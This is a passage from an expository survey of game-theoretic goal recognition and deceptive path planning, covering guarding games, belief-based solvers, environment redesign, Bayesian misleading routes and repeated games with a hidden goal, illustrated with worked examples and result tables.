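Guarding the nearer goal works very well against an honest actor. But an actor that drifts one block east can walk north without penalty, and the observer does no better than it would by tossing a coin. Under the hedging rule, the observer tosses a coin in the center column, but for each block the actor moves east, it cuts the chance of guarding B by only a third (to 1/3, 2/9 and so on), and it does the reverse to the west. The actor's penalty is then the same whether it walks up the center or drifts east. An actor that walks north before turning, whatever its goal, limits every observer to 7, so the best possible guarantee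 lies between 6.2 and 7.

The coin toss illustrates a simple lower bound. With *m* candidate goals, an observer that picks one uniformly at random earns at least *d* + *q*/*m* per step, whatever route the actor takes. Ang and colleagues use this to show that the game always ends, even when walking carries no penalty, because an actor that wandered forever would face unlimited losses against random guessing.

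### The linear program

The observer's best table solves a linear program. Let V(*g*, *s*) be the amount the observer can still expect to collect from an actor at *s* whose goal is *g*. The program is

maximize Σ P(*g*) V(*g*, *s*₀)

subject to

V(*g*, *s*) ≤ *d* + *q* *f*(*g*, *s*) + V(*g*, *j*), for every goal *g*, every point *s* other than *g*, and every neighbor *j* of *s*

V(*g*, *g*) = 0

Σ *f*(*g*, *s*) = 1 at every point *s*, with no *f*(*g*, *s*) below zero

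The top line is the observer's expected payoff at the start, averaged over the prior. The inequality limits the value of a position to what the observer collects now plus what remains after the actor's move. It must hold for every neighbor, including the one that suits the actor best. Maximizing then raises each value that affects the expected payoff to this limit. The next line sets the observer's payoff to zero once the actor has arrived, and the last has the observer guard one goal at a time. The program's size grows only polynomially with the size of the graph.

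Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual describes the actor. Its main variable, λ(*g*, *s*, *j*), is the probability that the actor has goal *g* and moves from *s* to *j*. For each goal, the probability flowing into a point must equal the probability flowing out, apart from the start, where the prior enters, and the goal, where the flow ends. The dual also has a variable for each point that is at least as large as the payoff from guarding any goal there, and it minimizes the sum of these variables. Dividing gives the actor's route probabilities:

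probability of moving to *j* from *s* with goal *g* = λ(*g*, *s*, *j*) / Σ λ(*g*, *s*, *j*′)

where the sum runs over all neighbors *j*′ of *s*.

### What the observer forgets

The guarantee holds even though the observer's strategy depends only on current positions. Against a fixed table, an actor with a perfect memory still faces fixed tolls, so the observer can secure the program's value. An observer with a memory can guarantee at least as much, because it can ignore what it remembers. The program can therefore understate the observer's best guarantee but never overstate it.

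Ang and colleagues leave open whether limiting the observer to position-only strategies understates how well it can do. Such strategies are known to be enough in stochastic games where both sides know the payoffs, but here only the actor knows the goal. Ang and colleagues suggest that little is lost, because the observer can already infer a lot about the actor's intentions from its position. Still, a position-only observer forgets useful facts, such as that the actor walked through A without stopping, which means its goal can't be A.

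In one example, a small map has four equally likely goals, A, B, C and D, with *q* = 1 and *d* = 0, and all its streets are one-way. The actor first goes to crossing L or crossing R. Goal C is one step beyond L, and goal D is one step beyond R. Both crossings also lead to a third crossing, X, and goals A and B are each one step beyond X.

Under its best table, the observer guards C at L, D at R, and either A or B at X by tossing a coin, and earns 1 on average. An actor bound for A or B loses nothing at L or R, so both routes are equally good for it and the dual has many solutions. In one, the actor picks L or R by a coin toss for both goals. In another, it always goes through L to reach A and through R to reach B. Both solutions limit a position-only observer to 1. But against the second, an observer that remembers the last crossing knows at X which goal the actor is heading for, and earns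 1.25.

The observer can therefore rely on its table against any actor, but an observer with a memory may be able to exploit an actor that takes its routes from the dual. On this map, the coin toss protects the actor completely, so memory does not improve the observer's guarantee. It is an open question whether the actor can protect itself completely on every map.

### Using the belief as the state

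An observer can use the actor's history without storing every past step if it keeps its belief up to date, as in one-sided partially observable stochastic games. *Solving Zero-Sum One-Sided Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which one player sees everything and the other sees only its own actions and some imperfect signals. Both choose their actions at the same time, so the informed player still doesn't know what the other will do.

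If both players lacked some information, each would have to consider what the other believes, what the other believes about its beliefs, and so on. Giving the actor full information avoids this regress. It also makes the model cautious for the observer, because a strategy that is safe against an actor who knows everything is safe against one who knows less. In Ang and colleagues' game, for example, the actor can't see which goals the observer has guarded, whereas in the one-sided model it would see every past choice.

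In a recognition game, a state would consist of the actor's position and its goal. The observer knows the position, so it only needs a belief about the goal. It updates this belief after each move using Bayes' rule, which requires the probability that an actor with each goal would make that move. These probabilities depend on the actor's strategy, so the solution method computes both sides' strategies together with the beliefs.

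A value function gives the best payoff the observer can guarantee from each belief. It plays the role of V in the linear program, except that there are infinitely many beliefs. *Dynamic Programming for One-Sided Partially Observable Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2016), an early paper on the approach, showed that in pursuit games the pursuers can base their strategy on only their own location and their belief about the evader, without an explicit record of past moves.

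Horák and colleagues approximate the value function from both sides. Their lower bound starts with the payoff the observer can guarantee by choosing actions uniformly at random, the same idea as the floor above. Their upper bound starts with the value of the game in which the observer sees everything. The program then repeats a cycle:

1. It plays the game forward from the initial belief, and at each step moves on to the belief where the gap between the bounds matters most, given the chance of reaching that belief.
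2. It stops when the gap is small enough for that depth.
3. It works back through the beliefs it visited and tightens both bounds at each one by solving linear programs for a single step of play.

The method provably converges. A second program extracts a strategy from the bounds, and this strategy guarantees the observer the value of the game minus a chosen error. The table shows how well the method scaled on one processor core. The stakes were about 100, and each run stopped when the gap between the bounds at the start of the game had fallen to 1.

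| Game | States | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pursuers and an evader, 3 × 3 grid | 143 | 2,671 | 4.5 seconds |
| Same, 3 × 8 grid | 3,171 | 92,531 | Gap of 1.245 after 10 hours |
| Intruder crossing two checkpoint zones, one guard in each | 964 | 9,633 | 640 seconds |
| Same, with a second guard in the first zone | 4,656 | 121,239 | 560 seconds |
| Patrol of 17 places, four steps to respond to an attack | Up to 856 | Up to 6,409 | 70% solved within 10 hours |

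A larger game isn't always harder to solve. Adding a guard to the checkpoint game made it almost five times as large but slightly faster to solve, because a single guard in the first zone faces a harder coordination problem. The largest of these games are still tiny compared with route-planning problems. An open 256 × 256 map with two candidate goals would have about 131,000 combinations of position and goal.

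Some of the same researchers have tried to extend this work. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2019) replaces the full belief with a smaller summary. According to Horák and colleagues, this handles larger games in one area of computer security but gives up the theoretical guarantees. In *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Public Observations*, Horák and Bosanský let both players have incomplete knowledge, provided that each can reconstruct the other's beliefs, and solve games with hundreds of states.

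None of these solvers fits the guarding game exactly. Horák and colleagues' proof requires future payoffs to shrink by a fixed factor at each step, whereas Ang and colleagues count every step equally until the actor arrives. *Solving Partially Observable Stochastic Shortest-Path Games* (2021) removes the shrinking factor, and reports that setting the factor very close to 1 in the older method isn't a workable substitute. But in that paper the player with incomplete information tries to reach a goal state, as a pursuer tries to reach an evader. In the guarding game the informed player travels, so somebody would have to adapt the method and its proof.

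The observer's best strategy can also depend on its prior. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher et al., 2026) studies an adversary that falsifies the other player's observations within set limits, and converts the problem into a one-sided game that a modified version of the solver can handle. It proves that in some of these games no strategy, even one with a full memory, is best for every starting situation. The guarding game has a simpler form of this dependence. Its linear program weights each goal by its prior, so an observer that revises the prior may need a new table.

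### Changing the terrain

The observer may also be able to change the map before the actor sets out. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how to alter an environment so that anybody in it reveals their goal as early as possible. They measure an environment by its worst-case distinctiveness, the length of the longest path that could begin shortest routes to two different goals.

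Keren and colleagues give the example of an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, each four steps up and two steps to the side. Passengers can walk up four steps before they have to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier just in front of the entrance reduces it to 0, because everybody must turn left or right immediately. Nobody has to walk farther, since each gate is still six steps away. Keren and colleagues require this of every change. Among the changes that reduce worst-case distinctiveness most, they prefer the one that removes the fewest actions.

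An ordinary planning program can compute the measure for two goals. It plans routes for two imaginary travelers, one heading to each goal, and counts each step they take together as slightly shorter than a step taken alone. If the reduction is small enough (below 1/6 per step in the airport), both travelers still take shortest routes, but they stay together as long as they can. The point where they separate gives the measure. With more than two goals, the program repeats this for every pair and takes the largest result.

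To find the barriers, the program only has to consider actions on the two travelers' routes, since removing any other action leaves the worst case in place. In tests on four standard planning domains, it found an improvement in 9% to 47% of problems, depending on the domain. In some problems no change can help without making a route longer.

The measure assumes that people take a shortest route, which suits airport passengers but not an actor with something to hide. On the street grid, the worst-case distinctiveness is 5, the length of the walk north, and closing the street that leads north from the start reduces it to 0. But an actor willing to take two extra steps can go one block east, five north and one west, reaching the midpoint between A and B after seven steps with both goals still possible. For this actor, the longest ambiguous path is seven steps whether or not the street is closed.

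An observer that trusts the redesign is worse off than one that knows its map is ambiguous, because it treats a first step east as proof that the actor is going to A. Keren and colleagues later extended their work to actors who may exceed the shortest route by a limited amount, which would include the seven-step path. But their actor still doesn't choose its detour with the observer in mind, and the measure doesn't capture how often an actor would take the detour or what the observer would lose.

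### Blocking streets in the guarding game

Ang and colleagues combine the redesign with their game. The observer may first block up to *K* edges of the graph, and both sides then play as before. Blocking can remove an edge completely or impose a penalty *M* on an actor that crosses it. The linear program changes in only one place:

V(*g*, *s*) ≤ *d* + *q* *f*(*g*, *s*) + V(*g*, *j*) + *M* *z*(*s*, *j*)

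Here *z*(*s*, *j*) is 1 if the observer blocks the edge from *s* to *j* and 0 otherwise, and at most *K* of these variables may be 1. Because the variables can't take values in between, the problem becomes a mixed-integer program, which can take exponentially long to solve. Trying every combination is no better, because a 6 × 6 grid has 120 one-way edges and 280,840 ways to block three of them.

The dual gives a quicker way to choose which edges to block. Summing λ(*g*, *s*, *j*) over the goals gives the probability that the actor uses the edge from *s* to *j*. A very small toll on that edge raises the observer's payoff by the toll times this probability, so the edge the actor is most likely to use is the most promising one to block. The greedy method blocks that edge, solves the linear program again, and repeats until it has used all *K* blocks. Solving again after each block gave consistently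 better results than choosing the *K* most likely edges at the start, because the actor changes its routes in response.

The method is a rule of thumb, since the calculation holds only for very small tolls and a large one may send the actor elsewhere. In an example with two equally likely goals, *q* = 10, *d* = 0, three blocks and a penalty of 10 per crossing, the observer's expected payoffs were:

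| Blocks | Observer's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0 |
| Chosen by the greedy method | 40.0 |
| Chosen by the mixed-integer program | 43.3 |

The greedy method achieved three-quarters of the possible improvement. Without blocks, a payoff of 30 means that the observer guards the right goal for three steps on average. The greedy method's 10-point gain is harder to interpret, because the payoff also includes the actor's penalties for crossing blocked edges. One extra step of correct guarding and one crossing of a blocked edge are each worth 10, so the gain doesn't show whether the blocks made the actor's goal easier to recognize or only added to its penalties.

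Ang and colleagues also averaged results over 1,000 grids with randomly chosen starts, goals and priors. The observer could block two edges in most of these tests. The greedy method's payoff stayed close to the exact one as they varied the number of goals, the grid size and the number of blocks. Its running time grew slowly with the number of goals, while the mixed-integer program's grew exponentially. Both slowed down considerably on larger grids, and the greedy method became the slower of the two as the number of blocks increased.

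The programs computed all of these values for the observer against a best-responding opponent. Ang and colleagues didn't compare the game-theoretic table with a simpler rule, such as guarding the most likely goal. The "exact" solution is exact only for position-only observers. Because *d* was zero throughout, the actor's detours carried no penalty except the risk of passing through points where the observer guards the actor's goal.

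### A road network where both sides control uncertainty

Xu and Yin (2019), in *Goal Identification Control Using an Information Entropy-Based Goal Uncertainty Metric*, let the observer delay the actor on some roads while the actor looks for a route that is both short and ambiguous. They give each road a score, *r*, based on how uncertain a recognition program would be about the goal after seeing the actor take it. In the airport example, the step up from the entrance scores 0.32 and the steps to the side score 0. The observer chooses which roads to obstruct within a budget. The actor then chooses a route, and the two sides maximize and minimize the sum over that route of

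(*c* + *x* *D* (1 + α*r*)) / (1 + β*r*)

Here *c* is the road's length, *D* is the delay on an obstructed road, *x* is 1 if the observer obstructs the road and 0 otherwise, and α and β set the weight of uncertainty. Such problems are called bilevel because the observer's optimization problem contains the actor's. Xu and Yin replace the actor's problem with its dual, which turns the two into a single mixed-integer program.

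Dividing by 1 + β*r* makes ambiguous roads count as shorter for the actor. With β = 1, an open road of length 1 that scores 0.32 counts as 1/1.32 ≈ 0.76, so the actor will accept a somewhat longer route if it hides the goal. The factor 1 + α*r* is meant to make delays on ambiguous roads count for more. But Xu and Yin set both weights to 1 in their tests, so the two factors cancel and an obstruction adds exactly *D* to the sum on every road, however ambiguous. In those tests, uncertainty affected the obstructions only through the routes the actor preferred.

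They tested the model on part of Chicago's road network, with 51 junctions and 113 roads. They measured how much of the total delay placed on the network lengthened the actor's route, and how much earlier, as a share of the route, a recognition program settled on the true goal. The table gives averages for the two possible true goals in each pair.

| Candidate goals | Delay that lengthened the route | Earlier recognition |
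|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 56.0% and 73.6% | 19.7% and 13.3% |
| 1 and 3 | 63.4% and 67.0% | 7.4% and 9.1% |
| 2 and 3 | 77.4% and 90.7% | 2.3% and 1.9% |

The obstructions slowed the actor in every case, but they were much less help in recognizing its goal, and they helped least where they slowed the actor most. An observer that mainly wants to learn the goal would need to weight delay and recognition differently.

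The model is also less strategic than Ang and colleagues' game. Xu and Yin compute each road's score in advance, from equal priors and a fixed model of how an actor behaves, and don't update it when the actor starts choosing roads for their ambiguity. The actor also settles on one best route for each goal. As with the deceptive planners, an observer that runs the same program therefore knows the goal as soon as the routes separate, even if the road there has a high score.

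## How does an agent mix direct and misleading routes?

An actor with one fixed route for each goal, like Xu and Yin's, can hide its goal for longer by choosing its route at random. The observer can exploit it, though, if it takes the misleading route too rarely or too often. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, work out the right frequency for a game with two possible goals.

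The actor travels along the roads of a map to one of two goals. Only the actor knows which one, but both sides know the prior probability of each. At each step the actor takes a road, and the observer sees which one and sends supplies to one of the goals. The amount is proportional to the length of the road, and the observer can't move supplies later. The actor wants to find as few supplies as possible at its true goal, and the observer wants the opposite, so the game is zero-sum. If the actor visits the wrong goal first, the observer learns the true one and can send supplies there for the full distance between the two.

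This game is close to the guarding game of Ang and colleagues, with no penalty for walking. But their observer had to choose before knowing the actor's next step and based its choice only on the actor's position, while the observer here sees the step first and may remember the past.

The solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which consists of a strategy for each side and a belief for the observer at each point in the game. Every move must be the best one given the belief at that moment. The beliefs must follow by Bayes' rule from how often each type of actor takes each step, whereas the cost-based posterior derives them from distances.

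Standard methods for finding such an equilibrium search a tree of all possible histories. Here the tree is infinite, because an actor can wander indefinitely. Rostobaya and colleagues instead start from a simple rule for the observer and build an actor's strategy that fits it.

### Guarding by new progress

Let A be the likelier goal and B the other. The observer keeps track of one number, *c*, the shortest distance to A from any point the actor has visited so far. After a step of length *w*, it uses

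probability of guarding A = (old *c* − new *c*) / *w*

and guards B the rest of the time. If the step leads straight toward A and brings the actor closer than ever before, the observer always guards A. If the step sets no new record, the observer always guards B. If a step of length 2 brings the actor one unit closer than before, the observer tosses a coin. The probability can't exceed 1, because a step of length *w* can't bring the actor more than *w* closer.

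At each step, an actor bound for A loses *w* times this probability on average, which equals the amount by which *c* falls. Since *c* begins at the shortest distance from the start to A and reaches zero on arrival, the losses add up to that distance whatever route the actor takes. Loops and detours change only when the losses occur. Stopping at B first doesn't help either, since the distance from B to A is at least as large as the part of *c* that remains.

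The observer guards A on every step that brings the actor closer to A, so it collects as much from an actor bound for A as it would if it knew the goal. It loses only when the goal is B. The rule uses the prior only to decide which goal counts as A, so it is the same whether A has a probability of 0.55 or 0.95.

### The best route to the less likely goal

An actor bound for B pays for its route's whole length, minus whatever progress it makes toward A on the way. It wants a route that is short but passes close to A. Let X be the point with the smallest total distance to the start, A and B. Adding up the payments under the observer's rule shows that the actor should go to B by way of X, and that it then pays

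*d*(*s*₀, X) + *d*(X, A) + *d*(X, B) − *d*(*s*₀, A)

On the street grid, X is the crossing five blocks north of the start. If B is the less likely goal, an actor bound for B loses 5 + 5 + 5 − 10 = 5, half of what it would lose if the observer knew the goal. It loses nothing while walking north, then 1 for each of the five blocks west.

On any grid without obstacles, this number equals β, the distance from the goal at which Masters and Sardina's naive observer can no longer be deceived. A strategic observer gains exactly the length of that last stretch. On other maps, an actor bound for B loses at least β, and sometimes more, because the map may have no single point that lies on shortest routes between all three places.

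### Three phases of belief

The observer's rule is part of an equilibrium only if the observer can't do better by abandoning it. The actor's strategy doesn't react to the observer's choices, so the observer can't gain by guarding the less likely goal now for a better position later. It should therefore guard the likelier goal at every step. The rule sometimes guards A and sometimes B, so whenever it guards a goal, the observer must believe that goal is at least as likely as the other.

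Rostobaya and colleagues divide the route to B into three phases, any of which may be missing on a given map.

| Phase | Observer's rule | Belief in A that justifies it | Belief the actor creates |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Always guards A | At least 0.5 | The prior |
| II | May guard either goal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| III | Always guards B | At most 0.5 | 0 |

An actor bound for B always takes the route through X, so an actor bound for A must create the doubt. It follows the same route through phase I. It then either takes the shortest route to A or continues along the route to B until the end of phase II before turning to A. If it misleads in this way with probability *p*, the belief in A during phase II is

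*b*(A) *p* / [*b*(A) *p* + *b*(B)]

where *b*(A) and *b*(B) are the priors. This equals 0.5 when *p* = *b*(B) / *b*(A). The actor takes the direct route with the remaining probability, 1 − *b*(B) / *b*(A). (One sentence in the paper gives these two probabilities the other way round, but its equation and its example agree with this version.) In phase III, every actor bound for A has already turned off, so the belief in A drops to 0.

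If the goals are equally likely, an actor bound for A misleads every time. With a prior of 0.6 for A, it misleads two times in three. With a prior of 0.9, it misleads one time in nine, because a few misleading trips are then enough to create even odds between the goals.

A small map with two possible destinations, A and B, shows why the agent has to randomize. The direct road from the start to A has length 4. Another road, of length 2, leads to a crossing X, which is 3 from A and 2 from B. The prior probability that the agent is bound for A is 0.6. An agent bound for B has to go through X, while an agent bound for A can take either road.

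Suppose an actor bound for A always took the direct road. Anyone on the road to X would then be going to B, and the observer would guard B there. An actor bound for A could go through X, pay nothing on the first road and 3 on the second, and save 1. Now suppose it always went through X. The observer would learn nothing on the first road, so it would guard A, the likelier goal, and an actor bound for A would pay 5 instead of 4. Only when it goes through X two times in three is the observer's belief on that road 0.5. (The step to X is already a detour for A, so the map has no phase I.)

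### When every guess is equally good

On the road to X, the shortest distance to A falls from 4 to 3 over a length of 2, so the observer's rule is to toss a coin. An actor bound for A then loses 4 on either route, and an actor bound for B loses 1 on the road to X and 2 after it, for a total of 3. The observer gains 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6 on average.

Since the belief on that road is 0.5, the observer would do just as well against this actor by always guarding A or always guarding B. The table compares the observer's average payoffs when the actor keeps its equilibrium strategy and when it adapts.

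| Observer's choice on the road to X | Actor keeps its mixture | Actor adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Always guards A | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| Always guards B | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 3.6 | 3.6 |

If the observer always guards A, an actor bound for A takes the direct road at a cost of 4, while an actor bound for B has a cost of only 2. If the observer always guards B, an actor bound for A always goes through X, at a cost of only 3. An observer who follows the cost-based posterior makes this second mistake. The posterior gives B a probability of 0.64 on the road to X, because that road is a detour of 1 for A and no detour for B.

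As with the misleading openings on the street grid, the observer has to choose the mixture that makes the actor's two options equally good. On this map, the observer does this by guarding A half the time, whatever the prior.

The rule doesn't always need to randomize. If the road to X consisted of two steps of length 1, the actor would be no closer to A after the first step and 1 closer after the second. The observer would guard B on the first step and A on the second, with the same total payments. On a grid with equal steps, the distance to A always changes by exactly 1, so the rule never randomizes. The actor gains nothing from knowing in advance which goal the observer will guard at each step.

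### Tests on grids

Rostobaya and colleagues give an example on a 10 × 10 grid with obstacles and two goals, whose prior probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. An actor bound for the likelier goal takes the direct route with probability 1/3 and the misleading route with probability 2/3, and loses 15 on average on either route. The value of the game to the observer is 11.4, so an actor bound for the other goal must lose (11.4 − 0.6 × 15) / 0.4 = 6 on average.

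The table compares what an observer using the progress rule and a greedy observer each collect from the equilibrium actor. The greedy observer calculates the cost-based posterior and always guards the most probable goal.

| Observer | Actor bound for the likelier goal | Actor bound for the other goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress rule | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Greedy | 8.3 | 15 | 11 |

The two averages are close, although the observers behave very differently. On the stretch where the belief is 0.5, the greedy observer's mistakes about one type offset its successes with the other. The remaining gap of 0.4 equals one wrongly guarded step on a route that the actor takes 40% of the time.

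But this actor wasn't trying to exploit the greedy observer. Against that observer, it loses only 5 by taking the misleading route to the likelier goal, compared with 15 by taking the direct one. If an actor always took the misleading route, the greedy observer would score at most 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 15 = 9, while the progress rule would still guarantee the observer 11.4.

Other tests used 20 × 20 grids with obstacles in 0% to 40% of the cells, and 200 random grids for each density. The start, the goals and the prior of 0.6 stayed the same. Rostobaya and colleagues measured the share of its full-information payoff that the observer loses because it doesn't know the goal. As the number of obstacles grew, this share fell on average but varied more from map to map. Obstacles help the actor if they lengthen the stretch that the routes have in common, and hurt it if they force the routes apart early.

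A separate set of four examples all used priors of 0.7 and 0.3. One map left no room for deception because the best route to the less likely goal immediately led away from the likelier one. At the other extreme, the less likely goal lay on the way to the likelier one. An actor heading for the less likely goal on that map incurs no penalty under the progress rule, because the observer guards the likelier goal until the actor stops.

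Ambiguous and exaggerated routes built by Dragan and colleagues' method both did worse against the progress rule than the actor's equilibrium routes, and the exaggerated routes did worst. An actor bound for the likelier goal has the same loss on any of these routes, so the whole difference comes from the actor bound for the other goal. Once that actor has passed X, moving one step closer to the likelier goal reduces its loss by at most one unit and can add two steps to its journey.

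On the grids without obstacles, the greedy observer made the same choices as the progress rule, so it did equally well. On these grids, X always lies on a shortest route to both goals, so phase II disappears and neither player has to randomize. The actor walks the shared steps first and then turns. Mixing is necessary only when the misleading route is a detour.

### More than two goals, and a guard with a secret

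The construction depends on having only two goals. An observer that doesn't guard A must be guarding B, so one probability describes its whole choice. With three goals, the observer would also have to split the remaining probability between the other two, and the progress rule doesn't specify how. Rostobaya and colleagues also assume that every move succeeds and that only the actor has a secret.

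The solution leaves the observer's beliefs undefined after moves that the actor never makes in equilibrium. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the rule depends only on the actor's closest distance to A. But an observer that follows the rule may fail to exploit the actor's mistakes.

*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) allows any number of goals and reverses the roles. The guard knows which of several places matters, and a traveler tries to work this out from where the guard sends its resources. The paper turns the game into a linear program whose variables combine the guard's strategy with the probability of each history. Solving this program gives a perfect Bayesian equilibrium without alternating between updating beliefs and updating strategies. However, the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. With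 four possible moves and two places to guard, each additional step can multiply the number by eight.

One example uses a 4 × 4 grid with two places, one of which is real. The guard earns 1 for each step on which it supplies the real place, and loses 25 if the traveler gets there. The traveler initially believes the first place is real with probability 0.2. The guard supplies the first place at the first step 71% of the time if that place is real, and 16% of the time if the second is real. Seeing supplies go to the first place therefore raises the traveler's belief to 0.53. Further along one route, the traveler comes to a crossing where this belief makes both places equally attractive, so the guard's mixture keeps the traveler from benefiting from what it learned.

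The guard loses 16.68 on average, 19% less than the 20.6 it would lose if everyone knew which place was real. Pan and colleagues also tested a guard that always supplies the real place. This guard still loses 16.68 against the equilibrium traveler, but it loses 20.6 against a traveler that expects this strategy, because that traveler learns which place is real from the first step.

### An observer that plans for the worst case

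In *The Eater and the Mover Game*, by Rostobaya, Guan and colleagues (2023), the actor is a Mover walking to one of two piles of bananas on an open grid. The observer is an Eater that consumes one banana per step, either from one pile or half from each. The Eater has no prior over the Mover's goal and maximizes the smaller of the amounts it would collect under the two possible goals.

When the Mover steps toward one pile and away from the other, the Eater eats from the pile the Mover is approaching. A step that brings the Mover closer to both piles or farther from both is ambiguous. After an ambiguous step, the Eater adds the amount it has already eaten from each pile to the Mover's remaining distance to that pile. It eats from the pile with the smaller total, or half from each if the totals are equal. The Mover's best reply is a shortest route with all the ambiguous steps first.

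On the street grid, the Eater takes half a banana from each pile on each of the five steps north, then a whole one from the true pile on each of the last five steps. It eats 7.5 bananas from the true pile in total. With equal priors, the progress rule also averages 7.5, collecting 10 if the actor is bound for one goal and 5 if it is bound for the other. The worst-case observer does as well on average here, and its result doesn't depend on which goal the actor has.

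Walking toward the false goal doesn't help the Mover. If it is going to B and starts by walking one block east, the Eater will favor A on the next step north, which saves the Mover half a banana. But the Mover then has to walk six blocks west instead of five, so it loses 8 bananas instead of 7.5. In one of the paper's examples, the Mover loses 4 bananas if it makes the ambiguous moves first, 5 if it turns toward its goal too early, and 6 if it first heads for the false one.

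The 2023 paper says the Eater's worst-case objective prevents this kind of deception. The open grid also matters, because the progress rule discourages the same step there: an actor bound for the less likely goal would lose 6 instead of 5 by taking it. When roads have different lengths, an actor may benefit from taking a longer route. On the map with the crossing X, an actor bound for A sometimes goes one unit out of its way without losing any more overall, because guarding A all the way would leave the observer worse off.

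### Hiding speed instead of a goal

Actors can also hide what they are capable of. In *Deception in Differential Games*, Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024) study a continuous-time game in which a gun turret defends a circular area against two attackers. The turret stops an attacker by pointing at it before it reaches the circle. Both attackers have the same top speed, either slow or fast, and only they know which.

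From some starting positions, the turret would have to turn one way against slow attackers and the other way against fast ones. The table shows how many attackers get through if the turret commits to a direction at the start.

| Turret's choice | Slow attackers | Fast attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Try to stop both | 0 | 2 |
| Make sure of one | 1 | 1 |

If the attackers exceed the slow speed, they reveal that they are fast. So they move at the slow speed whatever their true limit, in the direction that would suit fast attackers. Shishika and colleagues call a strategy information-limiting if every type acts identically, using only actions available to all types. However long the turret watches, its belief about the attackers' speed stays at its prior, as the observer's belief does in phase I of the route game.

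They prove that in some positions this forces the turret to guess. The range of angles from which it could still get the best result against either speed shrinks until it disappears, and the turret has to give up one result or the other before then. The attackers risk nothing by waiting, because slow attackers couldn't have guaranteed getting anyone through and fast attackers still get at least one through. In other positions, the turret can reach an angle from which the same turn is right for both speeds before it has to decide, so hiding their speed doesn't help the attackers.

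The paper doesn't specify what the turret should guess, because that depends on how bad each outcome is. To minimize the average number of attackers that get through, the turret should try to stop both when the chance that they are fast is below one half. Attackers whose true speed varies between encounters would have to consider that chance, as the actor does when deciding how often to mislead.

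### Misleading a statistical test

In the route game, the actor's beliefs about the observer are correct. Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025) drop this condition in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*. Their actor is a vehicle that has to keep its speed close to a planned value with little effort. It believes that the observer sees its position and uses a sequential probability ratio test, which weighs two hypotheses as data arrive, to decide whether the vehicle's motion is honest or follows a particular misleading pattern.

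The actor wants the test to favor the pattern, so it minimizes

cost of the main task − λ × E[log *L*]

where *L* is the probability of the motion under the misleading pattern divided by its probability under honest motion, and λ sets how much the actor cares about misdirection. The table shows averages over 10,000 simulated runs.

| λ | Cost of the main task | Average log *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | −96.98 |
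| 0.025 | 0.44 | −87.26 |
| 0.05 | 0.78 | −78.14 |
| 0.075 | 1.32 | −69.55 |

Misdirection this weak quadruples the cost of the main task, but log *L* stays far below zero, so the test would still classify the motion as honest. With these settings, λ can go up to 0.625, at which point the actor follows the misleading pattern exactly.

This model is a Stackelberg game, in which the observer commits first and the actor responds. The observer has agents inside the actor's organization who reveal the pattern and can replace it with another. The best replacement would be no pattern, but the actor would notice that, so Zhou and colleagues penalize the observer for straying too far from the original. In one example, log *L* falls from 23.21 to between 0.04 and 5.00, depending on the form and size of the penalty. When the two sides repeat the exchange, the misdirection almost disappears after two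 rounds.

This success depends on the leak and on an actor that accepts each new pattern without suspecting why it changed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a real opponent might refuse to accept the new patterns. The penalty stands in for suspicion, but the actor never infers anything about the observer from a changed pattern. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, an actor that knew such tampering was possible would have to treat the new pattern as evidence about the observer.

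## How much of a secret goal should be given away over a long contest?

The actor in the route game makes a single journey, but other actors make repeated visits in pursuit of the same secret goal, and the observer can learn from each one. Suppose a smuggler has goods hidden in one of two warehouses, A or B, and a guard doesn't know which. Every night the smuggler visits one warehouse and the guard watches one. The smuggler gains 1 by visiting the right warehouse while the guard is at the other, and nothing otherwise. In the morning, footprints show the guard which warehouse the smuggler visited, but the guard can't tell whether anything is missing. The smuggler has to visit the right warehouse to profit, but going there too often reveals to the guard where the goods are.

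Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out the theory of such contests in the 1960s, in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They and Richard Stearns were studying arms control negotiations, and Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* later collected the papers. Renault (2018), a survey with the same title, introduces the theory through three small games, one of which has the same payoffs as the smuggler's game.

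### The value of an unused secret

In the standard model, the goal is chosen at random once, and only the actor learns it. Both sides know *p*, the prior probability that the goal is A. They then play the same zero-sum game many times, choosing their moves at the same time and seeing each other's past moves. The table gives the smuggler's gain, which is the guard's loss.

| | Guard at B | Guard at A |
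|---|---|---|
| Goods in A, smuggler visits A | 1 | 0 |
| Goods in A, smuggler visits B | 0 | 0 |
| Goods in B, smuggler visits A | 0 | 0 |
| Goods in B, smuggler visits B | 0 | 1 |

The first two rows form the payoff matrix for goal A, and the last two form the matrix for goal B.

Suppose the smuggler ignores what they know about the goods. Their visits then reveal nothing, the guard's belief stays at *p*, and both sides are in effect playing the average of the two matrices, weighted by *p*. The value of this average game is called *u*(*p*). A smuggler who visits A with probability *x* earns *xp* on average if the guard is at B and (1 − *x*)(1 − *p*) if the guard is at A. These are equal at *x* = 1 − *p*, which gives

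*u*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)

When the two warehouses are equally likely to be the right one, the smuggler chooses between them by coin toss each night and earns 1/4 a night on average, because they pick the right one half the time and find it unguarded half of those times.

An honest smuggler, who always goes to the right warehouse, earns 1/2 on the first night, when the guard can only guess. From then on the guard stands at that warehouse and the smuggler earns nothing. Over ten nights the honest smuggler averages 0.05 per night, a fifth of what a smuggler earns by hiding which warehouse is right.

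### Three games, three amounts of disclosure

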